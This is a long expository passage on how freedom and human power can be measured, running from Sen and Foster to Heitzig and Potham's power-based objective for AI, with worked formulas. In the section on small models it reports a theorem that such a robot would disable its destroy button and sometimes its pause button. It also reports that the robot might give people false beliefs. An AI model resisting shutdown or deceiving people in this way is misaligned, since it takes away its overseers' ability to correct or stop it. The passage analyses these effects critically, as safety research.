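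The objection targets anonymity, which Sen calls the "principle of no choice". If having only the wonderful option gives as much freedom as having only the dismal one, the tie between the two menus of three follows by independence. Foster weakened the other two axioms in turn. If a second option is required only not to reduce freedom, one further ranking becomes possible, under which all menus offer the same freedom. If, in addition, adding an option to two menus must preserve their order but removing one need not, the axioms also allow rankings that count options up to some limit and ignore the rest. With a limit of five, a menu of fifty options ties with a menu of five. The excellent and dreadful menus tie under all these rankings, because the rankings depend only on size. To avoid the tie, one must give up anonymity or accept that adding the same option to two menus can reverse their order,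 and the second is much harder to believe.

One argument for anonymity is that a person who must take the wonderful option has no more say than a person who must take the dismal one. Carter (2004), in *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, argues that economists and philosophers have confused freedom with freedom of choice, and that separating them may settle several disputes about preferences and about similar options. One could then accept that neither person has any freedom of choice and still hold that they differ in freedom. But this means giving up the claim that a count of options measures everything we mean by freedom, and Sen is concerned with a person's real opportunity to live as she has reason to want.

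If only anonymity is dropped, the remaining axioms, independence and strict monotonicity, are compatible with a weighted count, in which each option adds its own positive number to the total. Foster asks whether these two axioms guarantee that such numbers exist. They do not. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg, who were studying judgments of probability, constructed an ordering of the subsets of a five-element set that satisfies conditions of this kind but that no set of weights can reproduce.

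Sen's own alternative, from 1991, uses the person's preferences without giving any option a number. One menu offers at least as much freedom as another if we can pair every option in the second with a different option in the first that she likes at least as well. The excellent menu therefore ranks above the dreadful one. A single excellent option and three dreadful ones cannot be ranked, because the excellent option can be paired with only one of the three, and she likes none of them as well. Foster calculates that when a person ranks five options without ties, the method cannot rank the two menus in about 15 per cent of comparisons. He considers this a minor drawback, but a robot that has to choose between two such menus would need another rule.

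Another difficulty is that the pairing rule assumes one fixed preference. Foster's example is Jill, a new graduate who wants above all to be a civil engineer. If she is certain of this and free to act on it, a menu containing only engineering is as good for her as one with twenty careers. On this view, a menu is worth as much as its best option, and the others add nothing. They can still matter if Jill does not yet know whether she will prefer engineering or teaching when she has to choose.

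### Options that nobody would take

Several economists and philosophers have tried to count only the options that make a difference to someone. Patrick Suppes, a philosopher after whom Sen named the independence axiom, proposed in 1996 that entropy should measure freedom. If a person would pick option $i$ with probability $p_i$, her freedom is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

When a person is equally likely to pick any of $n$ options, the entropy of her choices is $\log_2 n$, the same as her empowerment. Otherwise her entropy is lower, because unlike empowerment it depends on her actual habits. An option she would almost never take hardly counts. But by this measure Anna, who spends every afternoon at home, would have no freedom at all, although she could be at any of eight places.

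The measure also fails Sen's test. If the person with the dreadful menu is equally likely to choose each of her three options, her entropy is 1.58 bits, the same as for someone equally likely to choose each of three excellent ones. If we add an excellent option to the dreadful menu, and she would pick it 97 times in 100 and each of the others once, her entropy falls to 0.24 bits. The better the new option is, the more predictable her choice becomes, and the less freedom the formula assigns her.

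In 1982, Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested a criterion that depends less on one person's habits. In their view, an extra option meaningfully increases a person's choice only if a reasonable person might prefer it to the existing ones. Pattanaik and Xu similarly revised their own approach in 1998 to include all the preferences a reasonable person might have. The simplest version of the rule counts the options in a menu that a reasonable person might rank first.

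This does not resolve Sen's example either. Reasonable people may disagree about which of three dreadful options is least bad, so each option can be somebody's first choice, and the dreadful menu then scores 3, the same as the excellent menu. Adding an excellent option to the dreadful menu lowers its score to 1, because everyone ranks the new option first. The score depends only on what is in each menu, so it does not reflect that everyone would prefer the excellent menu.

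Foster's "effective freedom" repairs this by comparing across menus. One menu offers at least as much as another if, under every preference the person might turn out to have, its best option is at least as good as the other's best. To obtain a number, he counts the members of a menu's *effective set*, which contains every option in the universe of options that the menu matches or beats under all the possible preferences. Suppose the universe is the six options in Sen's example, and all reasonable people prefer any excellent option to any dreadful one but may rank the options within each group in any order.

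| Menu | Number of options | Options that could come first | Size of the effective set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three excellent | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Three dreadful | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One excellent | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| One excellent and three dreadful | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The effective set gives the answers that Sen's objection seems to call for. The excellent menu ranks first, a single excellent option beats three dreadful ones, and dreadful additions to a good menu add no value. But these results depend on which preferences the designer counts as reasonable. If only one preference is allowed, the measure depends only on the best option. If every conceivable preference is allowed, including a preference for dismal things over wonderful ones, no option can stand in for another, so the effective set is the whole menu and the measure just counts options again.

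### Options that are nearly the same

The other standard objection to counting is that it ignores how similar the options are. By anonymity, a traveller who can only take a blue car is as free as one who can only take a train. By independence, adding a red car to both menus preserves the tie, so {blue car, red car} ranks equal to {train, red car}. Most people would say that the traveller with the train has more choice. The problem is independence, because a red car adds less to a menu that already has a car on it. Counting similar options separately also lets a designer raise the score by splitting one goal into several variants.

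Empowerment counts the two cars as one option only if the traveller cannot tell them apart. If she can reliably tell red from blue, it gives the difference in colour the same weight as the difference between a car and a train.

Foster's effective set solves part of the problem. If nobody cares about colour, a red car and a blue car are equally good, so adding the second to a menu that has the first leaves the score unchanged. But the universe of options still lists both. If some people prefer cars and others prefer trains, a menu of one car has an effective set of two, the blue car and the red, while a menu of one train has an effective set of one. The car therefore scores higher than the train only because it comes in two colours.

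Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe, in a theory of diversity that they published in 2002, count features instead of options. An *attribute* $F$ is the set of all options that share some feature, and it has a weight $\lambda_F$, which is never negative. The diversity of a menu is the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its options has:

$$v(A) = \sum_{F:\, F \cap A \neq \emptyset} \lambda_F.$$

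Each attribute's weight is added once, however many options share the attribute. Suppose that being a car and running on rails each have a weight of 1, and being red and being blue each have a weight of 0.1. The red car and the blue car together score $1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2$, while the red car and the train score $1 + 0.1 + 1 = 2.1$. Counting options is the special case in which each option has a single attribute that no other option shares and every weight is 1, so counting amounts to assuming that no two options have anything in common.

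Diversity alone does not distinguish Sen's two menus, because three dreadful options can differ from one another as much as three excellent ones. The formula can rank a prison, a battlefield and a plague hospital below a university, an orchestra and a farm only if someone decides that the attributes of the second menu deserve larger weights. Even the smaller correction for similar cars requires such a decision, since a painter or a dealer in vintage cars may have good reason to give colour more than a tenth of the weight they give to being a means of transport.

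### Freedom apart from the particular options

The fullest philosophical defence of a measure that ignores the worth of options is Ian Carter's *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). Carter distinguishes the specific value of being free to do a particular thing, which depends on what the thing is, from the non-specific value of having freedom, whatever it is freedom to do. Money is a rough parallel, since a person has reason to want a hundred pounds before she knows what she will buy with it. Freedom has non-specific value because people do not know what they will come to want, or what they or others will discover by trying things that now look pointless, and because having choices to make is part of being an agent who is responsible for her own life. If freedom had only specific value, there would be little point in asking how free anyone is overall, because we could just list the good things she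 can do.

A second consideration is who judges the options' worth. If a government bans a thousand books that its critics consider worthless, a score that gives those books no weight records no loss of freedom, although readers have plainly lost some. Similarly, Isaiah Berlin argued that if a person were free just to the extent that she could do what she wanted, she could become freer by learning to want less, and a jailer could free his prisoners by persuading them to like their cells. An AI whose score depended on people's preferences could likewise raise it by changing those preferences. Counting options prevents this, because the number of options a prisoner has does not depend on how she feels about them.

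Carter's answer to Sen is that the person with three dreadful options may have as much freedom as the person with three excellent ones, but her freedom has much less specific value. Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, agrees that the quality of options does not affect how much freedom they give, but thinks it does affect the non-specific value of that freedom. He also values options for what he calls a diagnostic reason, which is that having them can teach people what they prefer and make them better at choosing.

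This seems a reasonable account of the word, but it helps a designer less than it may appear to. If the quantity of freedom can differ from its value, nobody should want a robot to maximise the quantity alone. Between the two menus, the robot should open the excellent one to Ben, and Carter's own distinction explains why. The banned books show that a score should fall when options are lost, whatever anyone thinks of them, but not that it should fall equally for every loss.

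The non-specific value of freedom is in dispute. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, sets out five conditions that he thinks must hold if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, and argues that they lead to a paradox. According to one of them, a menu has some of this value whenever rational people might differ over its best option. Sen's dreadful menu would therefore have some, since people might well differ over which option is the least bad. Carter's *A Measure of Freedom* tries to measure options by physical facts, without evaluating them. *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity* criticises its treatment of similar options, objecting that such a theory cannot accommodate a common judgement about how diversity bears on freedom.

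### Not knowing what people want

Another argument for counting options does not assume that freedom is valuable in itself. In 1995 the economist Kenneth Arrow suggested assigning a probability to each preference a person might turn out to have, and scoring a menu by the satisfaction she can expect from its best option. Foster notes that this can reduce to counting if all possible preferences are equally likely.

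Sen's six options, three excellent and three dreadful, show how. Suppose a person's satisfaction with an option is its place in her ranking, from 1 for the worst to 6 for the best, and she chooses her favorite from whatever menu she has. If we know nothing about her, so that all rankings are equally likely, her average satisfaction is 3.5 with one option, 4.67 with any two and 5.25 with any three. The excellent and dreadful menus have three options each, so they tie. But if we know that she prefers every excellent option to every dreadful one, and nothing about the order within each group, the excellent menu gives her 6 for certain and the dreadful menu 3. Sen's example is effective because we are not completely ignorant, and we need to know only a little about the person to see which menu is better.

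In the LessWrong post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) applies the argument from ignorance to AI. He maintains that a safe AI only has to empower people and does not need a detailed and accurate model of human values. His premise is *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to want the same means. Knowledge, wealth, health and influence help with almost any project, so an AI that increases these for Ben helps him whatever his project is. Cannell also thinks that learning the project would be risky, because people's values change, errors in a model of them compound, and an AI that locked in a mistaken model could do great harm. He thinks that handling this uncertainty correctly leads to spreading probability as evenly as possible over the goals a person might have. This is Arrow's calculation with Foster's condition added,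 and it faces the same objection, since pain or humiliation would serve few of the goals people might adopt.

Replying to critics under the post, Cannell gives a more exact version. Let $V$ be a person's true values, $P$ a measure of her power and $w_t$ the state of the world at time $t$. A planner that maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t P(w_t)$$

chooses nearly the same course as one that maximises the same sum with $V$ in place of $P$, provided that $V$ belongs to a wide class of values and that $\beta$ is close enough to 1. The number $\beta$ is a discount factor, which states how much a benefit counts if it comes one step later. At $\beta = 0.9$, a benefit twenty steps away counts for 12 per cent of an immediate one, and at $\beta = 0.999$ it counts for 98 per cent. The claim is thus about patient people with plans that need resources. Cannell grants that it does not hold for someone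 who wants to die, and that it covers only the long-term part of what people value. For the rest, he would have the AI learn from them directly.

Commenters raised objections about both limits. Charlie Steiner argued that an AI built to maximise his power would ignore what he wants the power for, and would favour his never using it, since using power uses it up. Its best strategy would be to turn him into someone who wants power for its own sake, whatever he had wanted before. Another commenter pointed out that people sometimes give up options on purpose, such as tourists who go down in a submarine and protesters who have themselves tied to trees. Cannell accepted that a pure empowerment objective would always favour saving power over using it, and suggested tuning the AI's discount factor to match the human one. The same commenter replied that this is hard to get right, because too short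 a horizon makes the AI short-sighted and too long a horizon makes it hoard power on people's behalf. The commenter cited an experiment in which a program sharing control of a simulated lunar lander tended to keep it hovering when the researchers weighted empowerment too heavily. Cannell answered that the game was too short, since a crew with limited fuel and years of life ahead would have the most options after a safe landing.

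Cannell's conclusion also doesn't fully match the score that the earlier robots computed. His argument concerns means that serve many ends, but the score counts every reachable outcome, including many that serve no end, such as the settings of ten light switches. The two agree only if the horizon is long enough for useful means to multiply the outcomes that a person can reach later. This can happen in Ben's case. Over one afternoon, the path to the two extra shops gives him 2 bits and the path to the clinic gives him 1.58. Suppose treatment at the clinic would improve his walking enough that he could reach eight places by the end of the month. Over a month, the clinic path gives him 3 bits and the shop path still gives him 2, so the robot clears the clinic path without any information about the worth of medicine.

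Sen's example has the same result when the options are dreadful because of what they prevent. Debt, prison and illness all close off later choices, so a count of options over a long enough horizon will be lower. But if the clinic could only relieve Ben's pain, and the pain did not restrict what he could do, the robot would clear the path to the shops at any horizon.

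## Scoring the goals a person can attain

A robot that counts reachable places ignores Ben's pain, but one that counts attainable goals can account for it, because "be free of pain" can be one of the goals. Heitzig and Potham, whose score counts such goals, cite Sen's *Development as Freedom* as an inspiration. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they built a first version of the score from a list of properties they wanted it to have. Their 2026 paper derives most of the formula from axioms.

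The robot works out how likely each person would be to attain each goal in the goal family if she tried, without guessing which goal she actually has. It does this using its world model and a behaviour model, which describes how each person would act if she had a particular goal.

### How attainable one goal is

The *goal-attainment capability* $C^g(s)$ of a person in state $s$ is 1 if $s$ already belongs to the goal $g$. It is 0 if $s$ lies outside the goal and nothing further can happen. In every other state,

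$$C^g(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[C^g(s')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that could happen next if the person pursued $g$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts each step of delay. A program can start from the final states and work backwards.

Suppose a minibus now stops at Ben's corner shop and takes passengers to the clinic. It turns up four days out of five, and if it doesn't, he can do nothing more that day. Walking to the shop takes one step, the bus ride takes another, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. At the clinic, his capability to see the doctor is 1. At the shop it is $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 1 = 0.72$, and at home it is $0.9 \times 0.72 = 0.648$. From home, his capability to buy groceries is 0.9, because he is sure to reach the shop in one step. His capability to be at home is 1 because he is already there, and his capability to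 visit his sister is 0 because he has no way of doing so.

The average covers what other people and the robot would do, as well as Ben's own actions. If the driver refused to let Ben board, Ben's capability to see the doctor would be 0, however many buses ran. The score therefore reflects Sen's conversion factors, as long as the two models do.

Six axioms support the recursion. Under one of them, a goal not yet attained always counts for less than one already attained, because goals can become irrelevant over time. Others make today's capability depend only on the range of capabilities that could follow. Many formulas satisfy these axioms, and Heitzig and Potham use the simplest, calling the choice pragmatic.

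### From capabilities to bits

*Individual power* combines the capabilities for all the goals in the family:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C^g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

The exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham recommend 2. The squares of Ben's four capabilities (1, 0.9, 0.648 and 0) add up to $1 + 0.81 + 0.42 + 0 = 2.23$. His individual power is $\log_2 2.23 = 1.16$ bits, as if he could choose freely among 2.23 goals. If the robot offered to drive him to the clinic in one step, the sum would be 2.62 and his power 1.39 bits. If it offered to drive him to his sister's house as well, his power would be 1.78 bits.

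Seven axioms lead to this formula. In the table, $f$ turns one capability into a contribution to the total, and $F$ turns the total into the score.

| Axiom | In plain words | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| I1, neutrality | The score depends on how attainable the goals are, whatever they are | The same $f$ applies to every goal |
| I2 | The score rises smoothly when any goal becomes more attainable | $f$ and $F$ are continuous and increasing |
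| I3, independence | A goal that is equally attainable in two states has no effect on which state ranks higher | The score has the form $F(\sum f(C))$ |
| I4 | Adding a goal that the person cannot attain changes nothing | $f(0) = 0$ |
| I5, reliability | Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises the score | $f$ curves upwards |
| I6, delay invariance | Discounting every capability by the same factor leaves the ranking of states unchanged | $f$ is proportional to $C^{\zeta}$ |
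| I7, composition | If a life has two unconnected parts, and each goal combines one goal from each part, the scores of the parts add | $F$ is a logarithm |

Delay invariance narrows $f$ to three kinds of function, two of which are undefined at zero, the capability for any unattainable goal. That leaves powers of $C$, and the reliability axiom requires an exponent greater than 1. As with empowerment in bits, scores for independent sets of goals add. If Ben can choose any of three lunches and, independently, any of four ways to spend the evening, he has twelve combined goals, and $\log_2 12 = \log_2 3 + \log_2 4$. The axioms leave only $\zeta$ and the unit to choose.

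The proof uses neutrality from its first step. Without it, each goal could have its own $f$, such as one that multiplies the contribution of seeing a doctor by ten. Independence resembles the axiom of the same name in Pattanaik and Xu's theorem and has the same problem with similar options.

The reliability axiom is meant to favour goals a person can attain for certain over a larger number that she might fail to attain. When $\zeta$ is 2, a person who can bring about either of two goals for certain has 1 bit of individual power, while a person with four goals, each of which she would attain half the time if she tried, has $\log_2(4 \times \tfrac{1}{4}) = 0$ bits. With $\zeta = 1$ the two would tie. But the axiom also favours improving goals that are already easy to attain. Raising Ben's capability to buy groceries from 0.9 to 1 would add 0.19 to his total, while raising his capability to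 see the doctor from 0.648 to 0.748 would add only 0.14. Someone who wanted to secure a threshold of each important capability, as Nussbaum does, would often put the effort where the person is furthest behind.

The main reason given for setting $\zeta$ at 2 is symmetry. If chance picks one of $k$ goals with equal odds whatever the person does, her score is $(1 - \zeta)\log_2 k$. At $\zeta = 2$, this is the negative of the $\log_2 k$ bits she has when she can choose the goal herself. This is an argument from mathematical neatness, but the value of $\zeta$ helps determine how many options the robot offers people.

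### How the score relates to empowerment

Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is never lower than empowerment when a person makes a single choice, the goals are exactly the possible outcomes, $\zeta$ is 1, and she is fully rational, meaning she always takes the action most likely to bring about her goal. The lift with two buttons shows how the measures compare.

| Case | Empowerment | Individual power, $\zeta = 1$ | Individual power, $\zeta = 2$ |
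|---|---|---|---|
| The lift always goes to the chosen floor | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The lift goes to the wrong floor one time in ten | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| The lift goes to the wrong floor half the time | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| The lift always obeys, but the passenger presses the wrong button one time in ten | 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

When $\zeta$ is greater than 1, the guarantee is weaker. Individual power is at least as high as a reduced version of empowerment, which subtracts $(\zeta - 1)$ times the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. The reduction is necessary because individual power can be lower than ordinary empowerment, as in the third row, where it is 1 bit lower.

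In the last row the inequality fails even at $\zeta = 1$, because the passenger makes mistakes. The proof also leaves out the discount for delay. If each ride in the perfect lift counted as a step with $\gamma = 0.9$, individual power would be 0.85 bits, while empowerment would still be 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra, Heitzig and colleagues allow $\gamma = 1$ and connect the two measures over many steps by a longer chain of bounds.

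The last row also shows that individual power, unlike empowerment, depends on how people actually behave. It uses the behaviour model, so any known human weakness lowers it. In the model that Heitzig and Potham sketch, a person sometimes acts from habit. Otherwise she chooses an action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is how well she expects the action to serve her goal. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and the larger $\beta$ is, the more reliably she takes the best action. $\beta$ may vary with the situation, which gives the robot a reason to bring about situations in which people think clearly.

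The model also includes her expectations of other people, and social norms enter through these expectations. If pedestrians expect each other to pass on the right, each reaches her destination more reliably when everyone does so, including the robot. Heitzig and Potham therefore expect their robot to follow norms that help people attain goals, and a simple empowerment robot to ignore such norms. They have not proved this, and it would not extend to harmful norms. A custom that keeps women from cycling alone, for example, lowers their goal-attainment capabilities, so a robot with an accurate model would gain nothing by upholding it.

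### Behaviour in small models

Heitzig and Potham prove four results about what a robot with this objective would do in games with one person, a few actions and a world model that is assumed to be correct.

In the first game, the robot chooses how many options to offer, each leading to a different goal. A robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many as possible, since each one adds to $\log_2 k$. A person who makes mistakes, however, picks the option she wants from a menu of $k$ with probability

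$$p = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1},$$

and her individual power is $\log_2(k\,p^{\zeta})$. Adding an option raises $k$ and lowers $p$. The best balance is at

$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1},$$

or about 19 options when $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$. Five options would give her 1.80 bits, nineteen give 2.40 and a hundred give 1.51.

A limit on the number of options seems right, but nineteen is high. She gets what she wants 83 per cent of the time with five options and only 53 per cent with nineteen. At $\zeta = 2$, the best menu leaves her with a success rate close to one half for any large $\beta$, not only for $\beta = 3$. Few people would be happy with a restaurant that brought them the wrong dish half the time. Setting $\zeta$ to 3 would cut the menu to nine or ten options and raise her success rate to about 70 per cent, so the neat argument for 2 does not settle which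 value to use.

In the next result, a person wants the robot to do A or B, and says the wrong one with probability 0.1 each time she gives an order. The robot decides in advance how many times in a row she must give the same order before it obeys, and if her orders differ, she starts again. With $\gamma = 0.99$, her capability to get the task she wants is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it asks once. A robot that maximised empowerment would not ask, because it does not model the chance that she misspeaks.

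The difference between asking once and asking twice is tiny and depends on details. At the same error rate, the robot in the 2025 version asks twice, because that version did not discount the first round of questions. The robot in this game also considers only the person's current power. If it gave weight to her later power too, it would ask more often, since carrying out an irreversible order ends her ability to choose. This is a mild form of Charlie Steiner's worry that a power-maximising AI would favour leaving power unused. Heitzig and Potham reply that the robot must eventually obey, because otherwise the person could not attain the goal and would never have had the power.

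A robot can also raise the score by making promises. In an example from the 2025 version, the robot can do task A or task B, and the person has two buttons. If the robot does A without asking, her score is 0 bits. If it promises that one button means A and the other means B, a person who makes no mistakes scores 1 bit. If it waits for her to press a button without saying what the buttons do, she assumes the worst and presses one at random, which gives her −1 bit at $\zeta = 2$, less than if she had no choice. A general theorem shows that with one perfectly rational person, a robot never does worse by committing to the plan it would have followed anyway, and usually does better, because she can then plan around it. Heitzig and Potham think that an empowerment robot would have no reason to make promises, but labeling the buttons would raise context-free empowerment too.

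The last theorem is about a robot that can enable or disable its own pause and destroy buttons. Each working button gives the person another choice. The robot's help also gives her power, which she loses during a pause and loses permanently if she destroys the robot. For most parameter values, the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. It disables the pause button too if she would use it very often or if she depends heavily on the robot's help. It leaves the destroy button working only if she is very unlikely to press it.

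The proof penalises low power differently from the paper's main formula, so its numerical thresholds are unreliable. The main formula gives a simple rule for the pause button. At its simplest setting, each additional bit halves the penalty. A working pause button adds 1 bit and so halves the penalty, but during a pause the penalty is $2^d$ times higher, where $d$ is the number of bits that the robot's help is worth. If the person pauses the robot with probability $p$ at each step, and the robot hardly discounts the future, it leaves the button on as long as

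$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - p) + p\,2^{d}\right] < 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p < \frac{1}{2^{d} - 1}.$$

The robot accepts pauses less often as its help becomes more useful. It accepts them up to about 14 per cent of the time if its help is worth 3 bits, but only up to 0.1 per cent of the time if its help is worth 10 bits.

Heitzig and Potham list this resistance among the possibly undesirable effects of their objective. Another is that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would lead them to frustrate each other's goals. They say it is unclear whether these effects are undesirable, since the robot would produce them only when doing so raises human power as the formula measures it. But people may want to switch a robot off because they think its estimates are wrong, and in that case those estimates cannot justify disabling the switch. Among other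 remedies, Heitzig and Potham propose building into the world model a small probability that the robot fails or turns against people, which would discourage it from making them depend on it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that individual power is a safe objective by itself.

### Combining the power of several people

A robot that serves more than one person needs a total. Heitzig and Potham define the present power of a group as

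$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where $I_h$ is the individual power of person $h$ and $\xi$ (xi) sets how strongly the total reacts to inequality. Each person contributes a penalty that shrinks as her power grows, so someone with enormous power contributes almost nothing. The main axioms are that it makes no difference who has which amount of power, that adding an all-powerful person leaves the total unchanged, and that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises it.

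With $\xi = 1$, if Anna has 3 bits of power and Ben has 1, their total is 0.68. Another bit for Anna would raise it to 0.83, and another bit for Ben would raise it to 1.42, so the robot helps Ben first. If it had money to divide between them, and power rose in proportion to money, it would make their power equal.

The protection is strongest for a person's last bit. If Anna and Ben each had 1 bit, no gain for Anna could make up for reducing Ben to 0. More generally, gains to $k$ other people who start with 1 bit each can never make up for this loss if $k \leq 2^{\xi} - 1$. At $\xi = 1$, this holds for only one other person, so the robot could take away Ben's last choice if that raised two others from 1 bit to 3 bits each. Protecting him against gains to a thousand people would require $\xi$ to be about 10. The protection is weaker among people with many options. At $\xi = 1$, removing one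 of Ben's options is acceptable if this gives at least two more to someone with the same number, or at least five more to someone with twice as many.

Heitzig and Potham relate this to the idea of minimal individual rights, but the formula protects a number of bits regardless of which options they represent. A person whose only choice is between two brands of washing liquid gets the same protection as one whose only choice is between eating and going hungry. London and Heidari's thresholds apply separately to each basic capability, so they can distinguish between these two cases.

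Similar formulas add up power over time and over uncertain futures, so that the robot prefers steady power to bursts and safe power to risky power. The robot is then more likely to take actions with higher scores, but it doesn't always take the best one. Heitzig and Potham advise against fully maximising their measure because it will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power.

### How close this is to Sen

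Like a capability set, the measure depends on what Ben could attain if he tried, whatever he actually pursues, so a man who fasts beside a full cupboard keeps his power. Another shared feature is that it doesn't matter who brings about the result. If Ben can have his shopping delivered by asking, his capability to get groceries is as high as if he carried them home himself. This fits Sen's effective freedom better than Cohen's view that freedom is something people exercise. But the robot doesn't know Ben's goal, so it can give him this freedom only by responding to what he does or says.

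Sen's capability sets contain combinations of functionings, and a person's score depends on whether the goal family includes combinations too. If the only goals are holding a full-time job and looking after her father, the woman who can do either but not both scores 1 bit, and so does a woman who can do both. Adding the goal "do both" would raise the second woman's score to 1.58 bits and leave the first's at 1.

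Whether the score reflects the harm attached to an option also depends on which goals are in the family. Suppose the goals are to vote, to stay at home, and to vote without coming to harm. A woman who can vote safely can attain all three and scores 1.58 bits, while a woman who would be beaten for voting can attain two and scores 1 bit. This improves on empowerment, which gave both women the same score. But if someone adds the goal "vote and be beaten", the threatened woman can also attain three goals, and the scores are equal again. Under neutrality, a designer who includes that goal cannot make it count for less than the others.

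The result is similar for Ben when the robot must choose between clearing the path to the clinic and clearing the path to two additional shops. If the goals are to be at home, buy groceries, see a doctor and be free of pain, clearing the clinic path increases the number he can attain from two to four, while clearing the path to the shops adds none. If the set also includes a separate goal for visiting each additional shop, clearing either path lets him attain four goals, and the robot is indifferent. The measure can therefore count relief from pain, which empowerment missed, but it gives that relief the same weight as a visit to the third shop.

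Heitzig and Potham accept this because they do not want the robot to depend on knowing what people want. Goals change, and behaviour often fits more than one goal. Ben's walk to the corner shop could mean that he wants bread, a chat with the shopkeeper or the bus to the clinic. Heitzig and Potham contrast their approach with *assistance games*, in which a robot learns a person's utility function by interacting with her. These games assume that such a function exists and that her behaviour can reveal it. A robot that had concluded that Ben wanted bread might have no reason to keep the bus running, whereas a robot that counts all three goals would have one.

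Heitzig and Potham's robot still needs a detailed model of human behaviour. The model must include Ben's habits, his mistakes, what he expects of others and the norms he follows, and it must predict how he would act for every goal in the family, including goals he has never had. An error in the model changes the scores just as a wrong guess about his wishes would. Heitzig and Potham single out this model as a place where wishful thinking could enter.

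Their reason also supports less than neutrality requires. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that individual power is the same as the score one would get by drawing a goal at random, with equal odds for each, and asking how likely success is. If $N$ is the number of goals and $\overline{C^{\zeta}}$ the average of $C^{\zeta}$ over them,

$$I = \log_2 N + \log_2 \overline{C^{\zeta}}.$$

For Ben's original four goals this is $2 - 0.84 = 1.16$ bits, as before. Equal odds are a natural starting point for a robot that cannot tell whether Ben wants bread or company. But how likely he is to want something is different from how much it would matter to him. A robot that cannot predict whether he will need a doctor this week can still know that, if he does, going without one would be worse than missing the third shop.

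## Checking whether influence lets people get what they want

The path to two more shops raised Ben's empowerment more than the path to the clinic did, although it let him reach fewer of the goals on his list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues examine how much influence and goal attainment can differ. They place a third quantity between empowerment and individual power, prove that the scores always fall in the same order, and construct cases in which one score is large and the next is zero.

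### How much events reveal about a goal

Suppose Ben phones for a taxi that serves four places: the clinic, the library, the council offices and his sister's house. A neighbour who sees only where the taxi drops him tries to work out where he wanted to go. The neighbour has no reason to favour any of the four, and so starts with $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of uncertainty. *Goal revelation* is the average amount by which watching reduces this uncertainty:

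$$\text{Rev}(s) = I(G; Z \mid s) = H(G) - H(G \mid Z, s).$$

Here $G$ is the person's goal, $Z$ is the whole path of events that follows from state $s$, and every goal on the list is equally likely at the start. If the taxi always goes where Ben asks, revelation is 2 bits. If it takes everyone to the library, revelation is zero, because Ben ends up there whatever he wanted. If it goes to the right place 80% of the time and otherwise to one of the other three at random, revelation is 0.96 bits.

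Revelation can fall short of its maximum because chance affects the results, as with the unreliable taxi, or because different goals lead to the same behaviour. If a hundred goals produce only two kinds of behaviour, that behaviour can reveal at most 1 bit about the person's goal. The shortfall does not always harm the person. If one walk to the corner shop gets Ben both bread and a chat with the shopkeeper, he gets what he wants in either case, but an observer can't learn which he was after. The main theorem excludes such cases by assuming that no path satisfies two goals.

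### Four quantities in order

Write $A$ for the person's actions over a fixed number of steps. The theorem states that

$$B(s) \;\leq\; \text{Rev}(s) \;\leq\; I(A \to Z \mid s) \;\leq\; \mathfrak{E}(s).$$

The term on the far right is empowerment, in the version that counts whole paths. The term next to it is the influence that the person's actions actually have as she pursues whatever goal she holds. Empowerment is the most influence that any behaviour could have, so the influence of her actual behaviour cannot exceed it.

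The middle inequality holds because the robot does not know the goal, so the goal can affect events only through what the person does. Events therefore cannot carry more information about her goal than her actions pass on to them. Ordinary mutual information would mismeasure what actions pass on, because it also counts people's reactions to events. If someone opens an umbrella whenever it rains, umbrellas and rain are strongly correlated, but the umbrella does not influence the weather. The formula uses *directed information*, which James Massey described in 1990 and which counts only how much an action helps to predict what happens next, given everything that has happened so far. Directed information is zero in the umbrella example. Realised influence exceeds revelation by the influence that the goal does not explain, such as the effects of dithering or trying things out. The two are equal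 if the person's goal determines what she does in every situation.

The remaining link turns individual power, the score that combines a person's chances of attaining each listed goal, into a floor under revelation. Imagine an observer who watches events and guesses that the person wanted whichever goal came about. Since no path satisfies two goals, the rule never gives two answers, and the guess is right at least as often as people attain the goals they pursue. Fano's inequality, a standard theorem, limits how uncertain someone can remain after guessing with a given success rate. With $I$ for individual power and $N$ for the number of goals, the result is

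$$B = c\,I + (1 - c)\log_2\frac{N - 2^{I}}{N - 1}, \qquad c = \frac{2^{I}}{N},$$

as long as $I$ is not negative. Below that the floor is zero.

For the taxi that is right eight times in ten, with $\zeta = 1$ and no discount for delay, individual power is $\log_2(4 \times 0.8) = 1.68$ bits and $c$ is 0.8. The floor is then 0.96 bits, equal to the true revelation. At $\zeta = 2$, the setting that Heitzig and Potham recommend, the floor drops to 0.49 bits. This is still correct but much less informative, because squaring reduces each capability before the bound uses it.

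The bound built from individual power is at the bottom of the chain, even though individual power itself can be higher than empowerment. In the lift that goes to the wrong floor one time in ten, the passenger has 0.85 bits of individual power (at $\zeta = 1$), which the formula converts into a lower bound of 0.53 bits. Her empowerment is also 0.53 bits, so revelation and realised influence, which lie between the two, must be 0.53 bits as well.

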